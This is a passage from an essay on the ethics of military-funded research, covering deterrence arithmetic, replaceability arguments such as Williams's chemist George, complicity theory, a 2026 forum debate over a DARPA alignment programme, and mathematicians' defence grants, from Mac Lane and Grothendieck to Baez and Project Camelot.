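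The possibility of nuclear war makes the last column of the table realistic, and is the strongest reason to think deterrence might be worth a great deal. However, Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, considers both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. If many cities burned, the smoke might cool the climate and kill more people than the explosions. Stronger forces might even raise the risk of war, because threats and shows of force are more common where American troops are nearby, and any of them could escalate. If the forces raised the yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points, they would add an expected 10,000 deaths a year to the 15,000.

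A scientist cannot tell from the tally of benefits and harms whether her country's forces save lives overall, but she does not always need to know. A patient whose chemotherapy is working still has no reason to accept an extra dose that does nothing against the cancer. Likewise, even if American power saves far more lives than it takes, this does not justify a war that contributed little or nothing to saving them. It is hard to see how invading Iraq in 2003 made a war with Russia or China less likely. A consequentialist would therefore do better to ask what a particular weapon or war adds. The evidence against some interventions is much stronger than the evidence against the whole system.

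### The people who die and the people who benefit

Even if American power saves more lives than it takes, the people who die in interventions are seldom the people whom deterrence protects, and nobody asked for their consent. If American forces saved 10,000 lives a year, spread evenly over the world's population, Iraq's share would have been about 40 a year, since about one person in 250 lived there in 2003. The war that began that year killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Few Iraqis therefore had reason to think that they benefited on balance from American power, even if people elsewhere, such as Belgians, could reasonably think that they did.

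The objection does not apply equally to every intervention. Kuwait's government asked for help in August 1990, as South Korea's had in 1950. In the spring of 1991, American forces protected Kurds in northern Iraq who were fleeing their own government. In these cases the benefits went largely to the country where the fighting took place. But a government's request does not mean that everyone who lives there consented, and the children who died in the bombing had not.

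A consequentialist can reply that the victims of a world war would not have consented to it either. If a state lets 10,000 people die to avoid killing 5,000, it is hard to explain to the 10,000 why their lives counted for less. A consequentialist may add that people who did not know where they would be born would choose the system with fewer deaths. This argument is less appealing because the danger does not fall on everyone even roughly at random. A child born in Baghdad in 1990 was much more likely to die in an American war than one born in Brussels. Some consequentialists therefore give extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. If deaths in interventions counted double, the break-even cut in the first example would rise from 0.15 to 0.3 points.

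A realist can reply that leaders owe protection to their own people first, and that no state could survive if it needed the consent of every foreigner it might harm. Michael Walzer called the sort of arithmetic used to justify Hiroshima "fantastic, godlike, frightening, and horrendous". Hendrickson agrees, but answers that refusing to consider the consequences would have been just as frightening. This is a fair point about a leader choosing between two terrible outcomes. It does little to justify the invasion of Iraq, because Iraq did not threaten American survival. A leader's duty to Americans also gives an Iraqi no reason to accept the result, and a scientist in another country no reason to help.

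Those who believe in moral constraints can say that comparing total harms and benefits is the wrong test. They hold that people have a claim not to be killed unless they give it up, for instance by attacking someone, and that an Iraqi shopkeeper does not give it up because deterrence is useful in Europe. Many of them still allow some wars, because the doctrine of double effect permits attacks that kill bystanders as a side effect of a sufficiently important military aim. But it is hard to justify a war fought for reputation this way. If a government bombs one country mainly to show others that it keeps its promises, the people it bombs suffer for the sake of its reputation elsewhere.

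A believer in constraints might therefore prefer the missile submarine, which has never fired at anyone, to the tank or the drone, but deterrence by submarine depends on a threat to kill millions of innocent people. Walzer reluctantly accepted nuclear deterrence on the ground that "we threaten to do evil in order not to do it". An engineer who helps to build the missiles makes it possible to carry out the threat, so she has to hope that deterrence always works.

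## Whether it matters that someone else would do the work

According to the replaceability argument, it is pointless for engineers to refuse to work on a weapon they think will do more harm than good, because somebody else will take the job. This argument can be used against nearly every individual refusal, since very few researchers are the only ones who could do a given piece of work.

### George and the keener chemist

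The standard example comes from Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which the philosopher Bernard Williams argues against the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge outcomes by people's happiness or well-being.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research for chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The older chemist is not keen on it either, but he points out that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the post will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He admits that the other candidate's zeal is one reason he wants George to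 have the job.

Williams thought that George should refuse the job. He also thought that a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept it and find the answer obvious, because George's family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly.

Williams blamed the utilitarian answer on a doctrine he called negative responsibility. It holds that if you know a worse outcome will follow from your refusal, you are responsible for that outcome, even if somebody else brings it about. He tested the doctrine on a second case, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and their captain offers Jim, a visiting botanist, the chance to save nineteen by shooting one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Williams accepted that Jim could have prevented this, but denied that Jim would have made Pedro shoot, because Pedro has his own intentions,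 which the doctrine ignores.

Williams used "integrity" to mean acting from the convictions and attachments that are most deeply one's own, rather than honesty or moral purity. His examples of these commitments include those to a person, a career and the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. A utilitarian can count George's opposition to these weapons only as one source of satisfaction among many, which George should give up if that would lead to the best overall outcome. But which outcome is best depends on what other people want, so what George does with his life would depend on his rival's zeal. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set aside, for that reason, a conviction he has built his life around.

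Williams did not think that a person's commitments always outweigh the consequences. In Jim's case he supposed that the utilitarian answer was probably right, though not obviously so. He suggested that it might matter that Jim's captives are standing in front of him, while George's victims are hypothetical. The stakes also differ, because Jim is certain to save nineteen lives and George can only slow some research. If George knew that his rival's zeal would lead to nineteen deaths, it would be much harder to agree with Williams that George should refuse.

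The appeal to integrity also applies to bad commitments as much as to good ones. The rival may be as deeply committed to chemical weapons as George is to abolishing them. Williams explains why it is a lot to ask George to give up his conviction, but George still needs a separate reason to think it is right.

### What George's refusal would change

Stated exactly, the replaceability argument compares two worlds, one in which George takes the post and one in which his replacement does. The difference that accepting makes, D, is:

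D = (P₁ − P₂) + (E₂ − E₁)

- **P₁** is the value of the project's results if George does the work. For a harmful project this is a negative number.
- **P₂** is their value if the replacement does it.
- **E₂** is the good that the replacement does elsewhere if George takes the post.
- **E₁** is the good that George does elsewhere if he refuses.

If D is above zero, accepting leads to the better outcome. If both chemists would do identical work, P₁ and P₂ cancel out, and the project itself gives George no reason to accept or refuse.

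The philosopher Derek Parfit defended this way of counting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water, who will be saved if four people stand on a platform to raise a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. The other four would rescue the miners anyway, so if all five stay, the ten die needlessly. Sharing the credit equally would still make staying seem better, because each of the five would be credited with saving twenty lives rather than ten.

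People tend to apply this reasoning only when it suits them. If an engineer excuses her work on a cruel weapon by saying that someone else would have designed it, she should also give up most of the credit for designing an air-defence missile that someone else would have designed.

Much depends on the replacement. Suppose the laboratory is developing a nerve agent, and a treaty will force it to destroy the weapon ten years from now. The weapon kills an average of 50 people each year it exists.

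| Who takes the post | Weapon ready after | Years in existence | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keen rival | 4 years | 6 | 300 |
| George | 6 years | 4 | 200 |
| Nobody for two years, then someone as slow as George | 8 years | 2 | 100 |

If the rival would certainly take the post if George declined, George slows the project down by accepting and saves an expected 100 lives. This is the older chemist's argument. But if skilled chemists are scarce and the post would otherwise stay empty for two years, the same work by George speeds the project up and leads to an expected 100 more deaths.

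George usually would not know which case he was in. Let q be the probability that the rival takes the post if George refuses, and suppose that the post otherwise stays empty. Refusing then leads to 300q + 100(1 − q) expected deaths, compared with 200 if George accepts. The two are equal when q is 50%, so George should expect accepting to result in fewer deaths only if he believes the rival is more likely than not to take the post.

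The second half of the formula can also change the answer. If the rival who misses out on the job goes to another weapons laboratory and brings an equally deadly project forward by two years, the 100 lives that George saved are lost there. If George could have found a job developing vaccines, E₁ might be larger than everything else in the sum.

The man who tells George about his rival is trying to persuade him to take the job. Recruiters have a reason to tell a candidate both that the project badly needs him and that it will go ahead just as well without him, though these claims can hardly both be true. A chemist with a new doctorate is probably easy to replace, but a leading specialist probably isn't, and whoever replaces her is likely to leave a gap in another project.

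### Small differences and no difference

The most careful study of this excuse is *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), by the consequentialist philosopher Jonathan Glover. The paper starts with a scientist who admits that it would be better if his country did no research on chemical and biological weapons, but adds, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he does not. Glover points out that the same excuse would justify working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone else is always willing to do those jobs.

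He separated two excuses that people often confuse: that my act makes only a small difference, and that it makes none.

Against the first argument, Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal, and each plainly harms somebody. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every villager's bowl, which holds a hundred beans. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anybody, yet the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that if it takes a hundred acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of it. An engineer who does a hundredth of the work on a cruel weapon therefore cannot excuse herself by saying that her part was small.

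The second excuse is harder to answer. A common reply is to ask what would happen if every scientist did the same. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, argues that this does not help once we describe the act fully. If every scientist accepted such a job *when an equally good scientist would otherwise take it*, nothing would change. Ignoring what other people will do can also be dangerous. A state that disarms because it would be good if all states did may be the only one to disarm, and be destroyed.

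Glover preferred to look for side effects. A scientist who refuses the post can look for more useful research, whereas a rival who missed out on it might not care whether his next job was useful. Refusing on principle may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without seeming a hypocrite. One person's refusal may also encourage others to refuse. The choice also affects the scientist himself. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can without being sacked, he has to deceive his colleagues every day, and that habit may spread to the rest of his life.

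But side effects do not always settle the matter. Glover describes a scientist nobody listens to, who has a large family and little hope of finding another job, let alone a useful one. He is nearly in George's position. If nothing else counts against taking the post, Glover thinks we should accept that it makes no difference. He adds, half joking, that it might sometimes be better not to publicise this conclusion, so he puts it at the end of his paper.

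### Clean hands

Williams had doubted that a utilitarian could use side effects, such as George's misery in the laboratory, to argue that he should refuse the job. If accepting is right, George's guilt is irrational by utilitarian standards. A utilitarian who gives weight to irrational distress would also have to count the distress of a prejudiced majority at the sight of a harmless minority, and might end up supporting the minority's removal. Glover has a partial answer. He thinks people need self-respect to go on acting morally at all, so a scientist's disgust with himself can affect others as well as being unpleasant for him.

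Glover's main reply to Williams concerned what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle. In his Nobel lecture, the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that a brave man may have to let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought that people who follow this principle when it makes things worse avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer the consequences. He compared them to the old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel is pulling out of a lake of fire by an onion she once gave away, her one good deed. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them away because the onion is hers, and the onion breaks.

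He also denied that utilitarians must lose their integrity. Someone who is revolted by experiments on animals may consider the medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. That person has changed their mind without losing their moral identity. And we can admire the character of someone who refuses to shoot a captive even if we believe the refusal was wrong.

In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams answered the charge that people who refuse just want to keep their own hands clean. He argued that to call a refusal self-indulgent is to accuse someone of caring more about being a good person than about the people affected. Anyone can have this motive, including a utilitarian who abandons a friend for the general good and admires himself for it. But we can't tell from the words "not through me" why someone refuses. A chemist may refuse because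 he is thinking of people suffocating, not of himself. Williams also denied that integrity is a virtue, since people who have it act from whatever they care about most deeply, not from a wish to have integrity.

This is a good defence of George's character, but the rival would still work just as fast. Someone who dies because the nerve agent was ready two years early has no reason to care why George refused. Williams's stronger argument is that if the world is better for having people who are deeply unwilling to make nerve gas, utilitarians have to be glad that such people will sometimes do what utilitarians call the wrong thing. Utilitarians can accept this without contradicting themselves, but they then have little reason to try to talk George out of refusing.

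### Harm that people do together

Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act by itself harms nobody. He imagined two people shooting him at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference, given what the other does, yet it would be absurd to say that neither acts wrongly.

Parfit applied this to acts with tiny effects as well. In his best-known example, a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference any one torturer makes, but together the torturers inflict severe pain. He thought each torturer who knows what the others are doing acts as wrongly as if he had tortured one victim by himself.

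Shrader-Frechette (1987) objected that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and size of harms, handles such effects better than Parfit's framework. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit wrote that he had been mistaken and that we never need to appeal to what groups do together, because the expected effects of single acts are enough. Each torturer adds a little pain for a thousand people, which comes to as much as severe pain for one. Each of two gunmen usually cannot be sure that the other will fire, so he has reason to think that his own shot may take a life. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because this made the other likely to go ahead. The theory has trouble only if they had no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit could then say only that their motives might deserve blame.

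Parfit's later, simpler view distinguishes two situations that a weapons engineer might confuse. Suppose that a thousand engineers develop a missile that will kill 500 people who should not have died, and that each engineer's work adds equally to the toll. Each is responsible for half a death on average, which is serious however small her part of the missile. But if a queue of equally good engineers is waiting for her job, her work leaves the number of deaths unchanged. She is like the person in another of Parfit's examples who brings a pint of water for wounded soldiers to a cart that is already full. If that person pours it in, a pint overflows and the soldiers get no more to drink.

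Even Parfit's original view does not clearly imply that George would be wrong to accept. George's case differs from that of the two gunmen, who both fire, because his rival would not work on the nerve agent if George took the post. George would form a group with his laboratory colleagues, since they would make the weapon together. However, Parfit's rule for the torturers applies only if the victims suffer most when every member of the group takes part, and they would suffer less if George took part and worked slowly than if he refused. If accepting is wrong, the reason must be something other than the difference George makes.

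### Complicity

Complicity is the responsibility a person takes on by knowingly contributing to or joining in a wrong that others commit. The philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), holds that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for it regardless of how much difference their own part makes. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference to the firestorm, but each airman set out to do his part in burning the city. Kutz thinks that if the raids were wrong, each airman is accountable for them.

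This fits how most people think about crime. A getaway driver cannot excuse himself by proving that another driver was available and that the robbery would have gone ahead without him. He took part, so the people he helped to rob can blame him.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin give a more detailed account in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). Unlike Kutz, they require an accomplice to have contributed to the wrong, though it is enough that the contribution could have turned out to be essential. How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the accomplice acted, how much they contributed, and whether they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. George would know what the laboratory is for, but he would not share its purpose, and poverty makes it hard for him to refuse, so he would deserve some blame, but less than his keen rival.

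Lepora and Goodin also think complicity can be the right choice. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of its organisers controlled the refugee camps across the border and took some of the aid for themselves. Aid workers had to choose between staying, which helped killers, and abandoning refugees. On this view, complicity always counts against an act but can be outweighed. George might be answerable for the nerve agent and still be right to accept, if he is confident he will save a hundred lives. Someone who treats the duty not to be complicit as a constraint would say that he must refuse anyway.

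It is also unclear how far George takes part in the research if he accepts the job in order to slow it. A saboteur in an arms factory is not an accomplice in any ordinary sense, but George has to do enough real work to keep his job, and that work contributes to the weapon.

Nobody can be complicit in something that is not wrong. An engineer who improves the air defences of a country under invasion helps others do what they may be entitled to do. Theories of complicity therefore cannot show that military-funded research is wrong. If a project is wrong for some other reason, these theories explain why "someone else would have done it" does not fully excuse the people who did it.

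### The AICRAFT exchange

In 2026, researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, argued about an offer from DARPA, which was funding a small programme called AICRAFT. The company running it, AE Studio, planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea. Each researcher would spend about four hours on the project and receive $1,000, and the most promising work might continue for three months. AE Studio advertised the programme on an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, with a deadline of 27 March. It argued that armed forces cannot use AI that behaves unpredictably or pursues hidden goals, so military demand could fund alignment research on a scale that charities cannot match.

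Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist who is openly anti-war, replied that an AI safety forum should not welcome such an offer. Rorvig called militaries "effectively the worst possible actors" when it comes to misusing AI and building AI that is dangerous by design, and argued that an AI system aligned with a military's goals is not safe unless it also has moral principles such as peace and respect for the law. Rorvig compared the advertisement to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference for cleaner oil extraction. Rorvig also called American actions in Iran and Venezuela serious violations of international law, and said that DARPA was necessarily part of them. Rorvig presented this as a personal view and accepted that most people on the forum might disagree.

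One sympathetic reply came from someone who had once refused to take part in an experiment on a living fly's brain because the fly might have been suffering. But they pointed out that AICRAFT was basic research (category 6.1), so objecting to military applications did not show that this work should not happen.

The sharpest reply was a replaceability argument. If alignment researchers refused all work funded by the Department of War, the department would build its AI systems anyway, with fewer and less able people working on alignment. Those who refused would bring about the outcome they feared by "optimizing for the feeling of clean hands". The reply dismissed Rorvig's call for moral principles as a wish because it came with no technical method. It judged the research only by whether it would make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely.

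Most of the premises on both sides are empirical.

| Premise | Who relies on it | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The department will build AI systems whoever refuses | The defender | Empirical |
| Without these researchers, the systems will be less well aligned | The defender | Empirical |
| Better alignment of military AI makes catastrophe less likely | The defender | Empirical |
| Only the chance of catastrophe really matters | The defender | Moral |
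| Militaries are the worst actors for misuse of AI | Rorvig | Mostly empirical |
| AI that serves a military's goals is not safe unless it also has good principles | Rorvig | Partly moral, partly about what "safe" means |
| A safety forum should not help a military to recruit | Rorvig | Moral, though its effects are relevant |

The first premise is well supported. When Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions, the Pentagon excluded the company but did not give up on AI.

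Whether someone else would do the work depends on how scarce the researchers are. The defender argued that the department has the incentive and the budget to solve alignment. If it does, it can probably hire other people to do the work. AE Studio said that alignment specialists are much scarcer than AI engineers. That would make each specialist's decision more important, but it wouldn't show which decision is better. In George's case, joining was harmful because chemists were scarce.

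The third premise is the hardest to judge. A more reliable military AI system should cause fewer accidents per use, but, as with more accurate bombs, commanders may use it so much more often that total harm rises. An alignment method might still do a lot of good if civilian developers could use it too. Another participant asked who would own the results and what it would take to publish them, which an applicant had good reason to find out.

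The defender also compared a world where every alignment researcher refuses with one where they take part, but no applicant was choosing between those worlds. There were only six places, so if a successful applicant had withdrawn, the seventh-best candidate would probably have taken the place. The effect of withdrawing was therefore the difference between the two people's ideas. That difference was probably small for most applicants, but it could be large for someone with an exceptional idea, because AE Studio wanted ideas that would otherwise go untested.

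The remark about clean hands is a claim about motive, and Rorvig's comment gives it little support. Rorvig began with personal values but then gave reasons based on what militaries do with AI. Williams would also have objected to the claim that people who refuse "bring about" badly aligned weapons, because the department would build those weapons for its own purposes, as Pedro would shoot for his. But the defender could drop both remarks and still have a serious argument about consequences.

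That argument does not fully answer Rorvig's point about the forum. Even if a petrochemical company would reduce pollution by recruiting at an environmental conference, the organisers could reasonably turn it away if they thought its presence would change what the conference stood for. Neither reply addressed the charge that the United States was breaking international law. If the charge is right and AICRAFT contributes to the unlawful operations, the fact that they would have gone ahead anyway is no excuse. But the programme consisted of two-week tests of ideas about alignment, and Rorvig did not explain how these would contribute to such operations.

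## Whether taking the money for basic research makes one responsible

Nobody can say which military operation, if any, a typical piece of basic research will contribute to. Many researchers who do such work on a defence grant conclude that they are not responsible for what the funder does. Their critics think that taking the money is enough to make them partly responsible.

### The defence of basic research

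Saunders Mac Lane, who founded category theory with Samuel Eilenberg in the 1940s, took American military money for years. Baez (2020) pointed out in a short forum discussion, *military funding of category theory*, that Mac Lane acknowledged this funding in two of his best-known books. In *Homology* (1963), he thanked the Air Force's research office for its "lively understanding of basic science". In *Categories for the Working Mathematician* (1971), he thanked the Air Force, the Navy and the civilian National Science Foundation for helping bring visitors to Chicago.

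People who defend such grants usually argue that the work is open, that the researcher chose it, that it would have been the same on a civilian grant, and that money spent on it is not spent on weapons. Mac Lane's case fits these arguments well. Anyone, including Soviet mathematicians, could read his books. Nothing suggests that the Air Force picked his problems, and the National Science Foundation was willing to support the same circle of people.

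Publishing openly is a good answer to the charge of arming one side, since the other side can read the same theorem, though an army with its own laboratories can do more with it than most readers can. Researchers' freedom to choose their topics is also a weaker defence than it seems. Suppose 100 mathematicians propose whatever they like, and the Air Force funds the ten proposals closest to its needs. Each of the ten chose freely, but the funding has still moved the field towards what the Air Force wants.

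Bob Coecke's account of his own career, in the 2021 discussion that Master started, casts doubt on the claim that the work would have been the same on a civilian grant. Coecke said that twenty years earlier category theory had been dying outside a few European computer science departments, and that he had been unemployed. He took money from military and religious funders because it came with no constraints. By his count, some 300 people came through the group he helped to build, and they now have groups of their own elsewhere. (The Air Force's offer of a million dollars followed a *New Scientist* cover, he said.)

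If Coecke is right, the money made a large difference, because no civilian agency was offering enough to keep the field alive. This makes the grants more valuable, but it also makes them partly a cause of any later military use of the research. A researcher cannot consistently claim both that military money saved a field and that it made no difference.

The claim that accepting a grant keeps money from being spent on weapons is weak for an individual researcher. Congress gives basic research its own lines in the defence budget, and the defence department needs approval to move large sums out of them. If a mathematician declines a grant, the money will probably go to another applicant rather than to weapons.

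Alexandre Grothendieck rejected this claim for a different reason, in an essay that appeared in English in a volume by Kaplansky, Jeffery and colleagues, *Queen's Papers in Pure and Applied Mathematics* (1971). He argued that advanced countries will always pay for science because they compete in technology and prestige. If they pay through the army, the army's share of public spending rises to match, and it has as many weapons as before. On those assumptions, a mathematician who takes the money neither arms nor disarms anybody, and any harm would have to come from what else the army gets in return.

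### What the military gets in return

Grothendieck argued that scientists who take military money are responsible because they lend the military respectability. He distinguished the few who work directly for the military from the many who collaborate "passively", by taking its contracts or going along with its sponsorship. He wrote that a scientist could earn about $2,000 from a summer contract with the American army and had only to acknowledge the army's help. That was about fifteen times the yearly income of one of the Vietnamese whom the same army was killing that summer. The comparison is powerful, but it does not show that the contract contributed to anyone's death.

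Grothendieck gave up his job over military funding. In *How I Became a Militant*, Grothendieck (1970) recalls learning by chance in November 1969 that the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques, the small research institute near Paris where he was a professor, had taken military subsidies for three years. The French defence ministry was providing about 5% of its operating funds, according to Gualtieri (2026) in *Survivre et Vivre*. The subsidies came with no conditions, and the administration had not told the professors about them. Two of his four colleagues wanted to keep the money, one was indifferent and one hesitated. All four would have given it up rather than lose him, but he could get no guarantee for the future, and he left in September 1970.

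This money came with no conditions, which makes it a hard case for anyone who thinks that military money is objectionable only when conditions are attached. Grothendieck thought that colleagues who took such money gave the military an "implicit endorsement", even if its colonial wars outraged them. He wrote that they helped to make the military look respectable and liberal.

Jade Master's essay "The Lie of 'It's Just Math'" brought the argument up to date in 2020. Leinster (2020), in a blog post also called *The Lie of "It's Just Math"*, quotes its four main claims about the US Department of Defense:

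- The department's real goal is access to the mathematical community, not just the mathematics.
- No mathematics is too abstract to be useful.
- The department wants to become a normal presence in mathematicians' other communities too.
- The department will lie to them.

In the comments, Master said the aim was not to shame people who had taken the money, some of whom did work Master valued very highly. Master complained that too many mathematicians notice the shades of grey and then draw no line at all.

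Funders' statements suggest that they expect something in return. In 2025 DARPA launched expMath, a programme that aims to speed up pure mathematics with AI. Space War quotes the programme's manager, Patrick Shafto, as saying its purpose is "to ensure continued U.S. technological leadership". In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research with no direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function, though Congress loosened the wording a year later.

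Coecke replied that the officials who helped him believed in good science and had "a hell of a job" justifying it to their admirals. He said some lost their jobs for giving money to people like him. This is a fair defence of the officials, but if they had to justify the grants to admirals, the institution expected a military reason for the funding even when the officials did not.

### What the calls for proposals ask for

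Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, looked for these reasons in the department's grant solicitations, which invite researchers to apply. They started with 46,175 solicitations from the US government's grants website, of which 9,292 came from the Department of Defense. After dropping files that were not PDFs, they had 7,187 documents, dated from late 2007 to late 2023.

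They put the documents in a searchable database and grouped those with nearly identical titles to find programmes the department repeats each year. They used a statistical model to sort passages into 40 topics. These tools helped them decide what to read, but the findings come from their own close reading. They concentrated on three programmes the department labels basic research, and on DARPA calls that mention AI.

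Many of the calls for basic research mention war. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asks in bold type for "blue sky" research, but its stated goals include new military capabilities and training students for "the defense workforce". Its topics include links between brains and machines that would help integrate "warfighters" with AI. In the programme's 2016 call, the purpose of such links was to help people recover from brain injuries. An Army call for historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could help target artillery. Another basic research call concerns an "Internet of Battlefield Things" and offers a route to further funding for applied work.

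Widder and colleagues also describe a recurring pattern that they call "one small problem". The funder praises a method for its successes, then says that it does not yet work in realistic conditions and gives this as the reason to fund more research. In a 2021 call, for example, the funder praised the success of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results) at chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. The calls shape research, but they also follow academic fashion. In several calls from 2017 and 2018, funders disparaged deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and one described its "crippling fragility". A few years later, funders presented AI as inevitable.

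The study has clear limits, some of which its authors state. They call their reading indicative, and do not say what share of all the basic research calls use battlefield language. They did not compare these calls with those from civilian agencies, which may also ask applicants to promise uses, or study the contracts that the department went on to award. A call describes what an agency hopes for, not which proposals won, what the winners did or whether a soldier ever used the results. A physicist might add a sentence about artillery to a proposal, then spend the grant measuring forests and produce nothing that the artillery uses. The authors are open critics of American militarism, although one of them, Gururaja, acknowledges that military money partly supports his own work.

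Still, the physicist who answered that call has read the sentence about artillery. The study provides little evidence of what basic research has done in war, but it makes it harder for applicants to claim they could not have known what the funder wanted.

### John Baez and CASCADE

A researcher who reads the funding call carefully may still find that the purpose changes later. John Baez had received few grants for most of his career when he joined CASCADE, a DARPA programme on designing complex systems. He worked as a subcontractor to the company Metron, and the money also supported two of his students.

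In a comment on Leinster's post, Baez wrote that he joined the project partly because it began with something harmless, rescuing sailors who had fallen overboard in a yacht race. The focus later shifted to "combat search and rescue", which made him unhappy. He suspected that such a "bait and switch" was routine.

Baez eventually quit. He was uncomfortable working for the military, as was one of the students, who had already left. But he said that perhaps the main reason was frustration. A "challenge team" set problems that Metron had to solve in months or sometimes hours, and hardly anyone had time for his more abstract ideas. The project led to new mathematics, and he did not regret joining it.

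This account shows that when the client sets the problems, a researcher can start on one purpose and end up working on another. But it is one person's memory of one project, and combat rescue can mean saving a pilot who has been shot down. It was also contract work, so it does not show that the Air Force would treat someone like Coecke the same way. Baez could leave because he was a senior professor close to retirement. A doctoral student paid by the project would have found it much harder.

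Baez did not conclude that all military money is bad. He later worked on biochemistry with a colleague who had a Defense Department grant, because he thought the benefits outweighed any harm. When Master asked how he could be sure, Baez said that he was not, and that he followed his instincts.

### Project Camelot and American social science

The historian Joy Rohde studies how defence money changed whole fields, which is harder to notice than a change in one project. In an article for the Stimson Center, she explains that American social scientists turned to the military after the Second World War because civilian agencies had little money for them, not out of natural affinity. The National Science Foundation was founded only in 1950, and until 1954 the law all but barred it from funding most social research.

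According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Ethical implications of defense funding in social science* (2023), which summarises the article, social scientists on defence money had by the 1960s stopped asking how to achieve peace and asked instead what the next war would look like. Nobody had to order them to do this, because people who want to go on working will tend to choose questions that have funding.

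The best-known case is Project Camelot, an Army project on the causes of revolution and political instability. In December 1964 its organisers wrote to scholars that they hoped to develop a model to predict and influence social change in developing countries. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who was teaching in Chile, declined to take part and told Chilean colleagues about the Army's role. An American anthropologist also approached Chilean scholars about the project, without admitting that the Army sponsored it. The resulting scandal reached the Chilean parliament, and the US defence secretary cancelled the project in July 1965, before the main research had begun.

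Rohde argues that research that seemed neutral or even kind at the scale of a single study was part of a "contested national security project" at the scale of world politics. A sociologist could have designed an honest survey of why Chilean peasants were angry. But the Army wanted many such surveys so it could help friendly governments prevent revolutions, and a Chilean who hoped for a revolution had reason to see the survey as an act against him.

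Camelot is good evidence that independence in daily work does not guarantee neutrality, but it is weaker evidence about pure mathematics. The Army had said what it wanted the sociology for, and knowing why people rebel is directly useful for stopping them. The link to military use is much less direct in Mac Lane's case. Camelot also produced no results that anyone used against Chileans, so the damage came from the deception and from what people learned about the sponsor.

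In *The Rise of the Contract State*, Rohde (2012) also finds that such work continued off campus, and argues that activists who drove Pentagon-funded institutes out of universities in the late 1960s and early 1970s unintentionally strengthened the ties between scholars and the Pentagon.

### Causing, foreseeing and endorsing

People who call a grant-holder "responsible" may mean that she helped cause some harm, that she could foresee it, or that she endorsed the people who did it. Each of these charges needs different evidence.

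A researcher helps to cause a harm if her work makes it more likely or worse. The source of the money often makes no difference to this, because a missile designer can use a published theorem whoever paid for it. But defence grants also pay to train students, some of whom go on to defence jobs, and they bring mathematicians into contact with military contractors. A university group may contribute more to the military through the students it trains on a defence grant than through anything it publishes.

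Someone who foresees a harm but does nothing to bring it about is not responsible for it, just as a weather forecaster is not responsible for a storm. But foresight affects how we judge a contribution, and theories of complicity usually require the contributor to know what she is contributing to. The physicist who read about artillery in the Army's call knows more than Mac Lane could have known about the military uses of category theory. Researchers can also foresee military uses of open work done without military money. Steve Huntsman told the category theorists that he read their papers for ideas for his defence work, so they can hardly say now that such use is unthinkable. Bryson doubted that any research is safely remote from use.

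Leinster, who wrote that he does not care about purity, thinks researchers should consider only the predictable consequences of their actions. He admits that this is difficult for mathematicians because no particular death can ever be attributed to them. A vague possibility of misuse is not enough to make a theorist seriously blameworthy, because nearly all knowledge could be misused. A specific use that the funder has described to her can be enough, especially if she can choose another problem.

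Endorsement does not depend on what anyone does with the results. In *A Report from the Front*, the physicist Harvey Brooks asked whether a university that does research for an armed service thereby endorses the country's military policy. On the face of it, it does not. A student who accepts a government loan does not endorse the government's wars, and everybody knows that people take grants because they need money.

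But researchers who take a funder's money can appear to approve of it even if they never say so, because the funder can list famous mathematicians in its brochures whatever they privately think. Coecke tried to prevent this by putting up a web page that said he took money from "war-mongers and religious fanatics", with a video of Black Sabbath's "War Pigs". He said the Navy's research office liked the page a lot. This shows how free he was to criticize his funders, but the Navy could still list him among the scientists it supported.

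The American military may not need such approval much. Baez cited a 2020 poll in which 72% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in it, compared with 51% for the medical system and 13% for Congress. Few voters have heard of Mac Lane. A respected professor's approval probably matters more to students deciding whether to take a defence job. A researcher is responsible for that influence, but it does not make her responsible for everything the army does. People who refuse on principle, as Kuipers does, may care about endorsement even if it has no measurable effect.

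The table shows how far each charge reaches the four ways of taking part.

| Way of taking part | Helping to cause harm | Foreseeing it | Endorsing the military |
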